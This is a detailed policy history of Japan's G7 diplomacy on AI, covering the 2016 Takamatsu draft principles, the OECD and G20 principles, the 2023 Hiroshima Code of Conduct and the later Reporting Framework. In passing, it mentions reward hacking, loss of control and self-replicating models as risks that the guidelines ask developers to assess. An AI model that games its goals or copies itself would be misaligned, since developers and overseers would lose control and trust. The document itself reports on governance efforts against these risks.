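# Japan's G7 diplomacy on AI, from Takamatsu in 2016 to the Hiroshima AI Process

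## What Japan proposed at Takamatsu in 2016, and what followed before 2023

Japan has twice used its year as chair of the Group of Seven (G7) to propose international rules for developers of artificial intelligence. In April 2016, at a ministers' meeting in Takamatsu, it circulated eight draft principles for AI research and development. In 2023 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of the most capable systems. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is also responsible for telecommunications and broadcasting, led the work both times. Japanese officials and commentators often present the second initiative as a continuation of the first. Whether it was depends on what Japan proposed in 2016 and how much of it the other governments accepted.

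The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It dates from the 1970s, when Helmut Schmidt of West Germany and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France wanted a place to coordinate on the world economy, as the German state secretary Matthias Machnig recalled in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016). The group has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and it cannot pass laws. Its presidency moves to another member every year. The country in the chair hosts the meetings and sets the agenda, but it cannot make the others sign anything. G7 declarations are therefore soft law, meaning written norms that are not legally binding and have effect only so far as governments and companies choose to follow them.

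### The proposal

The G7's ministers for information and communication technology (ICT) met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016. They had last met in Brussels in 1995, according to the local host council's slides, *Ｇ７香川・高松情報通信大臣会合における取組み*. Sanae Takaichi, then the MIC minister and later Japan's prime minister, chaired the meeting. The timetable in MIC's Japanese report on the results, *G7香川・高松情報通信大臣会合 開催結果* (2016), gives two and a half hours on the Friday afternoon and seventy minutes on the Saturday morning, for an agenda that also covered cybersecurity, the free flow of data and the use of ICT against global problems. Not every government sent a minister. The attendance list in MIC's *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016) has an assistant deputy minister for Canada and a director general for France.

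MIC's expert panel on AI, about three dozen people, mostly academics, had finished the eight principles two weeks earlier. They appear in the summary of the panel's interim report of 15 April, MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), roughly "the Wisdom Network Society that AI networking opens up". The principles covered the "AI network system", which the panel defined as an information and communications network system that includes AI.

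The panel expected these systems to develop in four stages. In the first, a single AI helps people, for instance over the internet, without linking to other AIs. In the second, AIs connect to one another and begin to coordinate whole areas of society automatically. In the third, the systems draw out people's latent physical and mental abilities, and in the fourth, humans and AI networks coexist.

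Many of the panel's concerns came from networking, including hacking, network faults, and the chance that many different AIs on one network would together produce events that nobody intended. The panel also listed loss of control, meaning a system running wild or a "superintelligence" that humans could no longer steer, but it expected this risk only in the fourth stage.

At the meeting Japan handed out a single page, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It contained these eight principles, here in paraphrase:

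1. **Transparency:** people can explain and verify how the AI network system behaves.
2. **User assistance:** the system helps its users and gives them suitable opportunities to make choices.
3. **Controllability:** humans can control the system.
4. **Security:** the system is robust and dependable.
5. **Safety:** the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
6. **Privacy:** the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
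7. **Ethics:** those who research and develop AI for networks respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
8. **Accountability:** researchers and developers answer to users and other stakeholders.

The paraphrase omits a difference in strength between the principles. MIC used "ensuring" for transparency, controllability and security, but only "giving consideration" for user assistance, safety and privacy. That wording is weak for the safety principle, which is meant to prevent deaths. MIC did not explain the difference on the page or define how to measure compliance with either kind of principle.

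MIC called for the other governments to begin discussing an international "AI R&D Guideline", but Japan did not ask them to adopt the list. The guideline would be modeled on the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security, and MIC wanted developers to take it into account. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy countries that writes policy standards for its members.) Press reports before the meeting had predicted something firmer. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), a preview in a Thai newspaper, described rules with which developers "will have to comply", including emergency stops for AI programs that get out of control. The same preview reported that the government hoped ministers would confirm that as many countries as possible should keep discussing the subject.

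Takaichi gave her reasons at the closing press conference. She said that people expect AI to match human intelligence one day, and that it will bring revolutionary change to the economy and society. The G7 and the wider world should therefore pool their wisdom so that AI contributes to human prosperity. She wanted the G7 to lead, together with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (the United Nations agency for telecommunications), first in assessing the effects of AI and then in developing principles for it, with industry and academia joining governments in the debate. Her argument was about where the technology was heading, and she did not cite any accident or particular system.

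### What the ministers adopted

The ministers adopted a charter, a joint declaration and an annex to the declaration. Japan's page on AI was not among them, and MIC lists it separately in the meeting's results as "Distributed material".

The G7's *Charter for the Digitally Connected World*, which sets out the ministers' longer-term goals, does not mention AI by name. The closest reference is a commitment to support the research, development and adoption of "emerging technologies", the last of six items under the heading of innovation.

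The Joint Declaration (G7, 2016) names AI in paragraph 27, in a list with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G mobile networks and robotics. The ministers reaffirmed that they would encourage research on all of these. They also planned to ensure that their policies considered the "broader societal and economic implications" of such technologies while remaining technology neutral, that is, without favouring or penalising any one technique. The paragraph contains no principles for developers and does not mention a guideline. The ministers left follow-up at future meetings to "the Presidency's discretion", which in 2017 meant Italy's.

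Japan's idea did get into the annex, "G7 Opportunities for Collaboration", in a diluted form. Japan, Germany and Italy welcomed joint study of services that use networked AI, autonomous systems and robotics, and said they would share information on "possible principles in development of networked AI". Only these three of the seven governments put their names to this, although the G7 encouraged all members in the introduction to consider joining in. It was also easy to get a project included, since each member used the annex to advertise its own (Canada's entries include a student internship scheme). Still, the annex is the only text adopted at Takamatsu that mentions principles for AI developers, so it deserves more attention than paragraph 27.

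Almost all the evidence on whether the other governments agreed to anything beyond that comes from the Japanese side, and its wording grows firmer over time. On the first day, The Japan Times reported Takaichi as saying that she was "generally supported" in calling for further discussion. In its English press release the next day, MIC wrote only that Japan "proposed" a study of networked AI and a discussion of possible principles, although other items in the same list begin with "we agreed". In its Japanese report of May, MIC wrote that the other countries had endorsed the proposal to start discussing development principles. A MIC advisory group wrote in July 2017 that the G7 had agreed to continue discussing a guideline, led by its members with help from the OECD. In March 2018 a MIC official told an audience that the participating countries had "agreed to" Takaichi's proposal (Tsuchiya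 2018, *Towards AI Network Society*).

The omission in the English release does not necessarily mean that anyone objected, since MIC recorded Japan's proposal on infrastructure in the same way. The accounts differ more in tone than in substance, because in each the other governments accepted further discussion. None of these sources reports that the G7 endorsed the eight principles themselves.

The press conference gives some independent evidence, which is mixed. Seven heads of delegation spoke after Takaichi, and none mentioned AI in their opening remarks. They talked about subjects such as data flows and connecting another 1.5 billion people to the internet. Takaichi returned to AI when the broadcaster NHK asked about the meeting's main outcome and Japan's plans for leadership. None of her guests spoke about it until a Kyodo reporter asked Ed Vaizey, the British minister for culture and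 the digital economy, what he thought of international basic rules for developing AI. Vaizey praised the Japanese government's "very sensible approach" in raising the subject and thinking about a set of ethical principles. He said the meeting had helped to push AI up Britain's own agenda, and that Britain would like to work with Japan on "refining these principles". His answer was warmer than diplomatic courtesy required, and it is the clearest support for the eight principles on record from another government at the meeting. But he did not commit Britain to any international rules, which the reporter had asked about.

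### From the draft guidelines to the OECD and G20 principles

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) kept working on the text. In December 2016, its *「ＡＩ開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けた国際的議論の用に供する素案の作成に関する論点整理* listed the points to settle before drafting a guideline, including a possible new principle of "collaboration". The G7 held a review meeting the same month. In March 2017 Japan hosted an international forum on AI networking. According to MIC's summary that year, the discussion leaned towards a non-regulatory and non-binding approach. Japan also asked Italy, which then held the G7 presidency, to continue work on the subject. MIC's *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration* lists development principles for AI networks among the priorities for 2017.

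The full draft came out on 28 July 2017 as the Conference toward AI Network Society's *国際的な議論のためのＡＩ開発ガイドライン案* (2017), or "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions". The Conference was an advisory group that MIC had set up in 2016. The draft now had nine principles. The first was collaboration, meaning that developers should pay attention to whether their systems can connect and work with others. The Conference described the draft as non-regulatory, non-binding soft law, because AI was still developing and it considered a guideline aimed at regulation inappropriate.

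The draft differed from the 2016 page in several ways. Its rules now covered "AI systems", which the group defined in terms of software that changes its own outputs or program as it learns in use, and applied to every such system that could be connected to a network. The group mainly had the specialised AI of the day in mind, but left room for a future general-purpose kind. The draft did not cover work inside a closed laboratory or a secure test environment.

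The wording also became weaker. MIC had wanted to ensure human control in 2016, but the 2017 text asked developers to "pay attention to" controllability. The Japanese texts changed in the same way, so translation does not explain the difference. The safety principle now covered harm to property as well as to life and body, but only harm done through actuators (the parts of a machine that move things) or other devices. In a footnote on transparency, the group added that it did not expect developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data.

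The draft did, however, explain what a developer might do, which the single page had not. Under controllability, developers were to try to test systems before release, in a closed environment if necessary. They were also to consider how well humans, or other trustworthy AI, could supervise a system in use and, if necessary, stop it, repair it or disconnect it from the network. The group listed reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its goal while acting against its developer's intention, among the risks to assess. It cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which suggests that someone in the ministry's circle was reading the technical safety literature quite early.

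Two months later, on 26 September 2017, the G7's ICT and industry ministers met in Turin under the Italian presidency and gave AI its own annex. In it, the ministers described recent events on AI as "building on the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu" and mentioned the guidelines of MIC's advisory group as an example (G7, 2017). This is the first G7 text to credit Takamatsu with anything on AI, and unlike MIC's own reports, it had the approval of all the members. But the ministers credited Takamatsu only with starting a debate, and they did not adopt the nine principles or the earlier eight. They acknowledged the importance of more research and discussion, on jobs and growth as well as on transparency, privacy and safety, and looked forward to further dialogue with the OECD's support.

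That dialogue began within weeks. On 26 and 27 October 2017 the OECD and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) held a conference in Paris, which MIC announced in *Holding International Conferences on AI* (2017). According to the summary in the OECD's *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies*, participants broadly agreed that the rapid development of AI called for national and international policy frameworks. In December the two organisations ran a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting, as reported in *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (Saez, 2018). Masahiko Tominaga, a vice-minister at MIC, recalled there that Japan had suggested in 2016 that the G7 lead the discussion on guidelines. Karine Perset, an OECD economist, said that the organisation had started its international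 dialogue on AI under Japan's leadership and might go on to write a high-level, non-binding framework.

The OECD's Council adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, on 22 May 2019. According to the chronology in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisation's digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group, which grew to more than fifty people from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the committee then turned the group's work into a draft. The OECD (2019) announced that Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania had signed up on the day of adoption, along with the 36 countries that then belonged to the OECD.

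There are five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- human-centred values and fairness;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

MIC had written for developers, but the OECD addressed everyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system, including the organisations that deploy and operate it. It also added five policy recommendations for governments. The result was again soft law, though it carried more weight than a page handed out at a meeting. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to carry out. The Council also told the committee to report on progress after five years.

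Japan held the presidency of the Group of Twenty (G20) in 2019. On 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD vote, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, with Japan's MIC minister, Masatoshi Ishida, among the chairs. Their statement (G20, 2019) included a set of G20 AI Principles, taken from the OECD's Recommendation and labelled "non-binding". The G20's leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka later that month. This extended the OECD's five headings to China, India and Russia, which belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

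## The 2023 presidency, from the Takasaki meeting to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct

When Japan took the G7 chair again in 2023, the members already differed on how to regulate AI. Before that year's meetings, Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divided them into two groups in the CSIS paper *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation*. France, Germany, Italy and Canada were moving toward broad laws with penalties. The three European countries would come under the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission had drafted in 2021, and Canada had its own bill. Japan, Britain and, for the moment, the United States preferred non-binding guidance, with binding rules only in particular sectors.

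Habuka thought the two camps were closer than they looked. Both drew on the OECD AI Principles, and both wanted developers of risky systems to assess their effects, keep records and inform the people affected. They differed mainly on whether a developer who failed to do so had broken the law.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the disagreement urgent. The chatbot became the fastest-growing app in history, according to Komiya's Reuters report, *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023). Italy took ChatGPT offline over possible breaches of personal data rules and lifted the ban on 28 April 2023, the day before the G7's digital ministers met. On 27 April, EU lawmakers had reached a preliminary deal on a new draft of the AI Act, with copyright measures for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Yasutoshi Nishimura, Japan's industry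 minister, wanted the G7 to agree instead on "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation".

### What the ministers agreed at Takasaki

The ministers met on 29 and 30 April in Takasaki, about 100 km northwest of Tokyo. Nishimura shared the chair with Takeaki Matsumoto, the minister for internal affairs and communications, and Taro Kono, the digital minister. AI was one of six subjects on the agenda, according to *Results of G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023).

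The G7 ministers opened the AI section of their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) by writing that "we initiated an international discussion on AI principles" in 2016, and that this helped pave the way for the OECD's principles. They credited the G7 as a whole and did not name Takamatsu or Japan's eight principles.

The ministers' main aim was "interoperability" between national AI rules. They did not define the word, but it generally means that countries keep different rules while a developer can satisfy several sets of them without starting afresh each time. In its most ambitious form, as Habuka had described it, a certificate or impact assessment required in one country would also count in another. The ministers did not go that far, but they stressed the importance of discussing interoperability, accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", and supported shared tools such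 as technical standards, which would make assessments of AI systems comparable across borders.

In Annex 5 to the declaration, the G7 (2023) set out an action plan for this. The members would:

- make companies and others more aware of work on international AI standards, help them take part in it and encourage them to adopt the results;
- try to hold a workshop or roundtable on risk management, auditing and possible certification schemes;
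- work with the OECD, UNESCO and others on ways to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy;
- encourage developing and emerging economies to adopt the OECD AI Principles.

The plan is modest. It has no deadlines and includes certification, the item closest to real interoperability, only as a workshop topic. In CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, Habuka pointed out that the G7 had also not addressed how standards would connect with each country's law, so a company might meet an international standard and still face conflicting legal requirements.

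Newspapers also reported five principles for new technologies. The Spokesman-Review's *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, ‘responsible AI’*, a reprint of a story by Japan's Yomiuri newspaper, listed them as the rule of law, respect for human rights, due process, democracy and making use of opportunities for innovation. In paragraph 34 of the declaration, however, the G7 (2023) named only the first four as principles and added that governments should put them into practice "while harnessing the opportunities of innovation". The paragraph is about emerging technologies in general and is addressed to governments designing rules, so it gives AI developers nothing specific to do. It includes Nishimura's word "agile", but the ministers applied it to "governance and legal frameworks", which could include the Europeans' laws as well.

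That balance apparently took some bargaining. Asia News Network (2023) reported, from unnamed sources, that Europe strongly resisted one policy proposed for the text, which was meant to strike a balance while some members were tightening their rules on ChatGPT. The Europeans were believed to fear that Japan and the United States would hold the discussions back and leave them unable to impose tough rules of their own. This is a single account of a closed negotiation, but it fits the published wording, since the clause on varying policy instruments protects the freedom to impose such rules.

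In one paragraph of their declaration, the ministers made the decision with the longest-lasting consequences, which was to plan further G7 discussions on generative AI. They suggested five themes: governance, intellectual property (including copyright), transparency, disinformation (including manipulation by foreign states) and responsible use. They wanted help from the OECD and from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international initiative the G7 had helped launch in 2020.

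### From generative AI to "advanced AI systems"

The leaders took up this plan at their Hiroshima summit three weeks later. In paragraph 38 of their communiqué of 20 May, they told ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI Process by the end of the year, through a G7 working group and in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' summary, the suggested themes were the same five. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the purpose as "discussions on generative AI". The leaders had not yet asked for any principles or a code of conduct.

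The ministers took on considerably more when they met online on 7 September. The meeting lasted one hour, according to the Japanese government's summary, so officials must have settled most of the text beforehand. In their statement (G7, 2023), the ministers committed themselves to guiding principles and an international code of conduct for developers, and called the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They also received a report on generative AI that the OECD had compiled over the summer from the members' priorities. The concerns in it were close to the themes of May, with privacy, fairness, security and safety added.

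The ministers also now wrote of "advanced AI systems", with a focus on generative AI and foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks). Unlike "generative", "advanced" describes how capable a system is rather than what it produces, and this difference affects which dangers belong in the discussion. Copyright and disinformation, both prominent in May, are problems with content. By October the G7 was also asking developers to check whether their systems could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or could replicate themselves. None of these concerns had been among the themes that the leaders suggested at Hiroshima.

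The new subject was narrower in one respect, because the final Code of Conduct is for developers of "the most advanced" systems, including the most advanced foundation models and generative systems. The leaders' request in May clearly covered ordinary image generators, but the Code probably does not.

The ministers gave little explanation for the change beyond the rapid advance of the technology. American policy may have had some influence. Inflection AI, itself a developer, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code builds on existing commitments such as those made at the White House in July 2023. The Code's wording gives this some support, since its first action refers to "organizations making these commitments", a phrase that is natural in a pledge but odd in a guideline that no company had signed.

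The September statement included ten draft principles for developers. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the G7 agreed on a version for public comment and met with outside stakeholders on 9 October, during the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. Three weeks later, on 30 October, the leaders welcomed the finished Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). Britain's AI Safety Summit opened two days after that.

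The G7 strengthened the September draft in several places. It added an eleventh principle, on training data, personal data and intellectual property. It extended the first principle from measures before release to the whole life of a system, added incident reporting to the principle on sharing information, and dropped "endeavor to" from the principle on fixing vulnerabilities. But it gave developers more room on two technical points. It now called for watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated content only "where technically feasible", and it replaced "alignment with" international technical standards with their adoption "where appropriate".

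The last step came on 1 December, when the G7 (2023) ministers adopted the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts:

1. the OECD's report on generative AI;
2. the Guiding Principles, in one version for developers and another for all AI actors;
3. the Code of Conduct for developers;
4. joint projects, for example on fighting disinformation and on labelling AI-generated content.

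Most of this already existed, but the ministers added the projects and the Guiding Principles for all AI actors. These extend the eleven October principles to everyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI systems, where each principle is relevant to them. They also add a twelfth principle, on responsible use, which encourages people to improve their own and others' digital literacy, including their understanding of how AI can worsen the spread of disinformation, and to cooperate in finding new risks and vulnerabilities. The ministers did not change the October text for developers.

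They also adopted a work plan for 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency. The plan was to recruit more governments and companies, propose ways to monitor what the companies did, and open a website listing those that had committed to the Code.

The leaders endorsed the package on 6 December. The G7's *Joint Statement* (2023) called it "the first successful international framework" with guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. The package was five days old, so "successful" can only have referred to the governments' agreement, which they reached quickly, about seven months after the Hiroshima summit.

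### The eleven actions and the seven risks

The Guiding Principles for developers have the same eleven headings as the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which also explains under each heading what a developer might do. The G7 wants developers to apply the actions throughout a system's life and did not sort them by stage, so the grouping here is approximate. The numbers are those of the Code.

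| Stage | Action | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks | Test the system in secure settings and at several checkpoints, using both internal and independent external testers, and document the work |
| | 6. Invest in security | Protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms, servers and data against outsiders and disloyal staff |
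| | 8. Prioritise research on risks | Carry out and fund research on safety, security and social harms, and invest in tools to reduce them |
| | 9. Work on the world's greatest challenges | Give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education |
| | 11. Take care with data | Manage the quality of training data to limit harmful bias, and protect personal data and intellectual property |
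| After release | 2. Find and fix problems in use | Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, for instance by paying rewards |
| | 4. Share information and report incidents | Tell other developers, governments, researchers and civil society about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards |
| In public | 3. Report what systems can and cannot do | Publish a transparency report for every significant new release |
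| | 5. Adopt and disclose risk policies | Set out who is responsible for managing risk and how, train staff in it, and publish the policies, including those on privacy |
| | 7. Help users to recognise AI-generated content | Develop watermarks or other ways to trace content to the system that made it, where technically feasible |
| | 10. Advance international technical standards | Help to write standards, and use them where appropriate |

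The third action is the easiest for an outsider to check, because anyone can see whether a developer has published a transparency report. The report should cover the developer's safety evaluations, the system's capabilities and significant limits, and its effects on matters such as discrimination and privacy. It should also include the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave) done to judge whether the system was ready to leave development. The ninth action is the hardest to check, because it is an appeal about what to build, and almost any large AI company could point to a project in health or education.

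Most of the specific dangers come under the first action. The G7 named seven kinds of risk for developers to consider when they design their tests:

1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, such as AI making it easier for people, including non-state groups, to develop, design, acquire or use weapons.
2. **Offensive cyber capabilities**, such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in software. The G7 noted that the same abilities can be useful for defence and may belong in a system for that reason.
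3. **Risks to health or safety**, including those that arise when systems interact or use tools, for example by controlling physical equipment or interfering with critical infrastructure.
4. **Self-replication**, meaning models that make copies of themselves, and models that train other models.
5. **Risks to society, individuals and communities**, such as harmful bias, discrimination, or breaches of the law, including privacy and data protection law.
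6. **Threats to democratic values and human rights**, including help with disinformation and harm to privacy.
7. **Chain reactions**, in which one event sets off others with serious effects on as much as a whole city, field of activity or community.

The seven risks overlap, and privacy appears twice. By 2023, companies and regulators had long experience of discrimination and data breaches, while self-replication was still mostly a worry about future models. The G7 did not rank the risks or estimate how likely each was.

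### What the G7 left open

The G7 did not define "most advanced" by computing power, test results, number of users or any other measure, so developers cannot be sure whether the Code applies to them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, suggest that the governments wanted room to adapt as the technology changed. That is a sensible reason, since a fixed definition might have dated quickly. But without one, each company decides for itself whether it is covered.

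The Code also sets no thresholds for danger. The G7 wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, undermine democratic values or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This is the firmest passage in the Code, but the G7 did not define "substantial" or name anyone to judge it. Developers are only to "devote attention" to the seven risks "as appropriate". So if a company tested a model's usefulness in making weapons and got an alarming result, nothing in the Code would specify how bad the result must be before the company has to delay the release.

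The Code is voluntary by design, with no penalties and no inspector to check compliance. The G7 promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD and others, and this work later led to the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire for developers. Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that such soft law can still have practical force. Companies may follow the Code because they expect binding rules later, business partners may write it into contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for harm. All three are plausible, but each depends on someone outside the G7 process choosing to use the Code.

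The same gaps made it easier for governments with very different laws to agree. According to an article by the Government of Japan, the drafters kept the wording somewhat abstract so that people with different perspectives could accept it. In the article, Yutaka Matsuo, the chair of the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, calls it "a great achievement" to have still included some specifics. He was not a neutral judge, but the list of seven risks partly supports his claim.

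The G7 also explicitly allowed for legal differences between its members. The ministers had written in September that members could apply the principles through laws, voluntary commitments or a mixture, and the Code again allowed jurisdictions their "own unique approaches". It set out actions for developers to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules. The European Union therefore made no concession by endorsing the Code. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) described the voluntary Code as a complement to the binding AI Act, which EU legislators were then finishing. Japan could endorse the Code without passing a law.

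Copyright is a good example of how this worked. Japanese law, as Habuka described it, allowed developers to download and process data to build AI models, while EU lawmakers were adding copyright measures to the AI Act. Under the eleventh action, the G7 "encouraged" organisations to adopt "appropriate safeguards" for intellectual property, including copyrighted material, and told them to comply with the applicable law. Neither side had to change its position, and the G7 left unresolved whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work.

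The G7 wants developers to follow the whole Code "in line with a risk-based approach", a term the ministers had already used at Takasaki. Habuka had warned after the summit that its meaning varied from country to country. Under the EU's AI Act, it meant sorting systems into four categories by their purpose and users. In the American government's voluntary risk framework, it meant assessing each system by how likely and how severe any harm would be. A company could therefore take a "risk-based approach" in the American sense and still have to do most of the work needed to comply with European law.

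## How the Hiroshima AI Process has worked since 2024

When Japan passed the G7 presidency to Italy at the end of 2023, only G7 members had endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process and its voluntary Code of Conduct. To keep the process going without the presidency, Japan needed other governments to support it and companies to show that they were using the Code. Japan set up a group for the governments, and the G7 asked the OECD to work with the companies.

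### The Friends Group and its partners

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 at a side event of the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. The group started with 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*.

Joining the group requires little of a government. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) explains that Japan expects members to "support the spirit" of the Guiding Principles and the Code. Members do not have to pass a law or make their companies take part, and they meet mainly to exchange information. The group also gave Japan a position that outlasted its G7 presidency. In July 2025 the group's chair was Yoichi Iida, an adviser at MIC, who also chaired the OECD's Digital Policy Committee.

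Officials from about 40 countries came to Tokyo for the Friends Group's first in-person meeting on 27 and 28 February 2025. At the meeting, Japan launched the Partners' Community, a voluntary body for companies, international organisations and others that support the group. It was meant partly to bring more developers into the Reporting Framework. MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* lists 16 founding members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank. Anthropic had joined by October 2025, when MIC published its *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community*.

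Both groups have grown steadily. The Friends Group had 69 countries plus the European Union in August 2026, and the Partners' Community had 52 members in October. These are the latest totals from MIC's lists, which Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reported for a Japanese news site in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

| Date | Friends Group | Partners' Community |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 49 (May 2024) | 16 (February 2025) |
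| Mid-2025 | 56 (May) | 23 (July) |
| February 2026 | 62 | 36 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| Autumn 2026 | 70 (August) | 52 (October) |

Government attendance has not kept up with membership. Only 34 of the 66 members, including Japan, took part in the second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, and nine sent someone of ministerial rank. Fewer members took part than a year earlier, when the group was smaller. Of the 38 partner organisations, 32 came, according to MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*.

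The meeting ended with the Friends Group's Action Plan 2026, a set of voluntary projects for the following year. MIC's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* outlines six of them and names who will carry them out:

- workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the Reporting Framework (the OECD, MIC and Thailand's foreign ministry);
- seminars and web pages on AI governance and transparency (MIC, government bodies from Egypt and Singapore, and partners such as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft);
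- a study of how the Reporting Framework fits with national frameworks (MIC, a Singaporean agency and Fayston Preparatory School, a school in South Korea);
- an online collection of examples of AI applied to social problems (MIC, companies and international bodies);
- courses at an "AI academy" on skills, infrastructure and small or multilingual AI systems (the World Bank and MIC);
- training programmes for AI specialists in developing countries (Japan's aid agency JICA, Microsoft and others).

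MIC takes part in five of the six projects and JICA in the other. Apart from Japan, only Thailand, Egypt and Singapore have government bodies on the list. For now, the Friends Group looks more like an audience for a Japanese programme than a body in which 70 governments work together. The study of national frameworks may matter most, because it addresses interoperability, a goal the G7 ministers set at Takasaki. If companies could reuse their answers to meet national requirements, they would have a practical reason to report.

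### How the Reporting Framework works

To carry out the 2024 work plan, the G7's digital working group asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor use of the Code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). After a pilot, the G7 agreed on a questionnaire in December 2024, and the OECD opened the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025.

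The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, according to a guide that MIC wrote for companies in June 2026. Together the sections cover all eleven actions in the Code. Teramura and Iida gave examples of what each one asks about:

1. **Risk identification and evaluation:** how the organisation defines and classifies different types of AI risk.
2. **Risk management and security:** what it does about risks and vulnerabilities over a system's life.
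3. **Transparency reporting:** how it tells others about the results of its evaluations.
4. **Governance and incident management:** how it explains its risk policies to users and the public.
5. **Content authentication:** whether it uses labels, watermarks or similar tools to identify AI-generated content.
6. **Research and investment:** what work it supports on safety and on tracing the origin of content.
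7. **Human and global interests:** whether it helps people to understand what AI can and cannot do.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the reporting rules. An organisation in an eligible country answers every question and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the country is eligible, that no answers are missing and that the links work. They may ask for additional information that stays private. The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website, with the organisation's name and logo. The organisation must report again at least every twelve months.

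Nobody in this procedure checks whether the answers are true. The OECD's staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", and the OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code. It can remove an organisation that gives false information or acts inconsistently with its own report. But the rules do not assign anyone to look for such cases, so the OECD would probably depend on journalists, researchers or former employees to find them.

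Nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese, published reports in the first round in April 2025. By 1 May 2026 the total had reached 25, including nine from Japan, according to MIC's guide. The American participants were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and a small research and education service. Meta and xAI had not reported, nor had any Chinese developer. The framework does not restrict reporting to the companies that build the most advanced systems, and Fayston Preparatory School had also filed a report.

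### Version 2.0

The OECD replaced the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after testing a revised version with organisations from seven countries. The first version relied mainly on free text. In version 2.0, several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, which makes the form quicker to fill in and the answers easier to count. It also distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that only deploy AI, so that each can focus on the relevant questions. According to the OECD (2026), the changes were meant above all to attract small and medium-sized companies, and to keep up with newer technology such as AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help).

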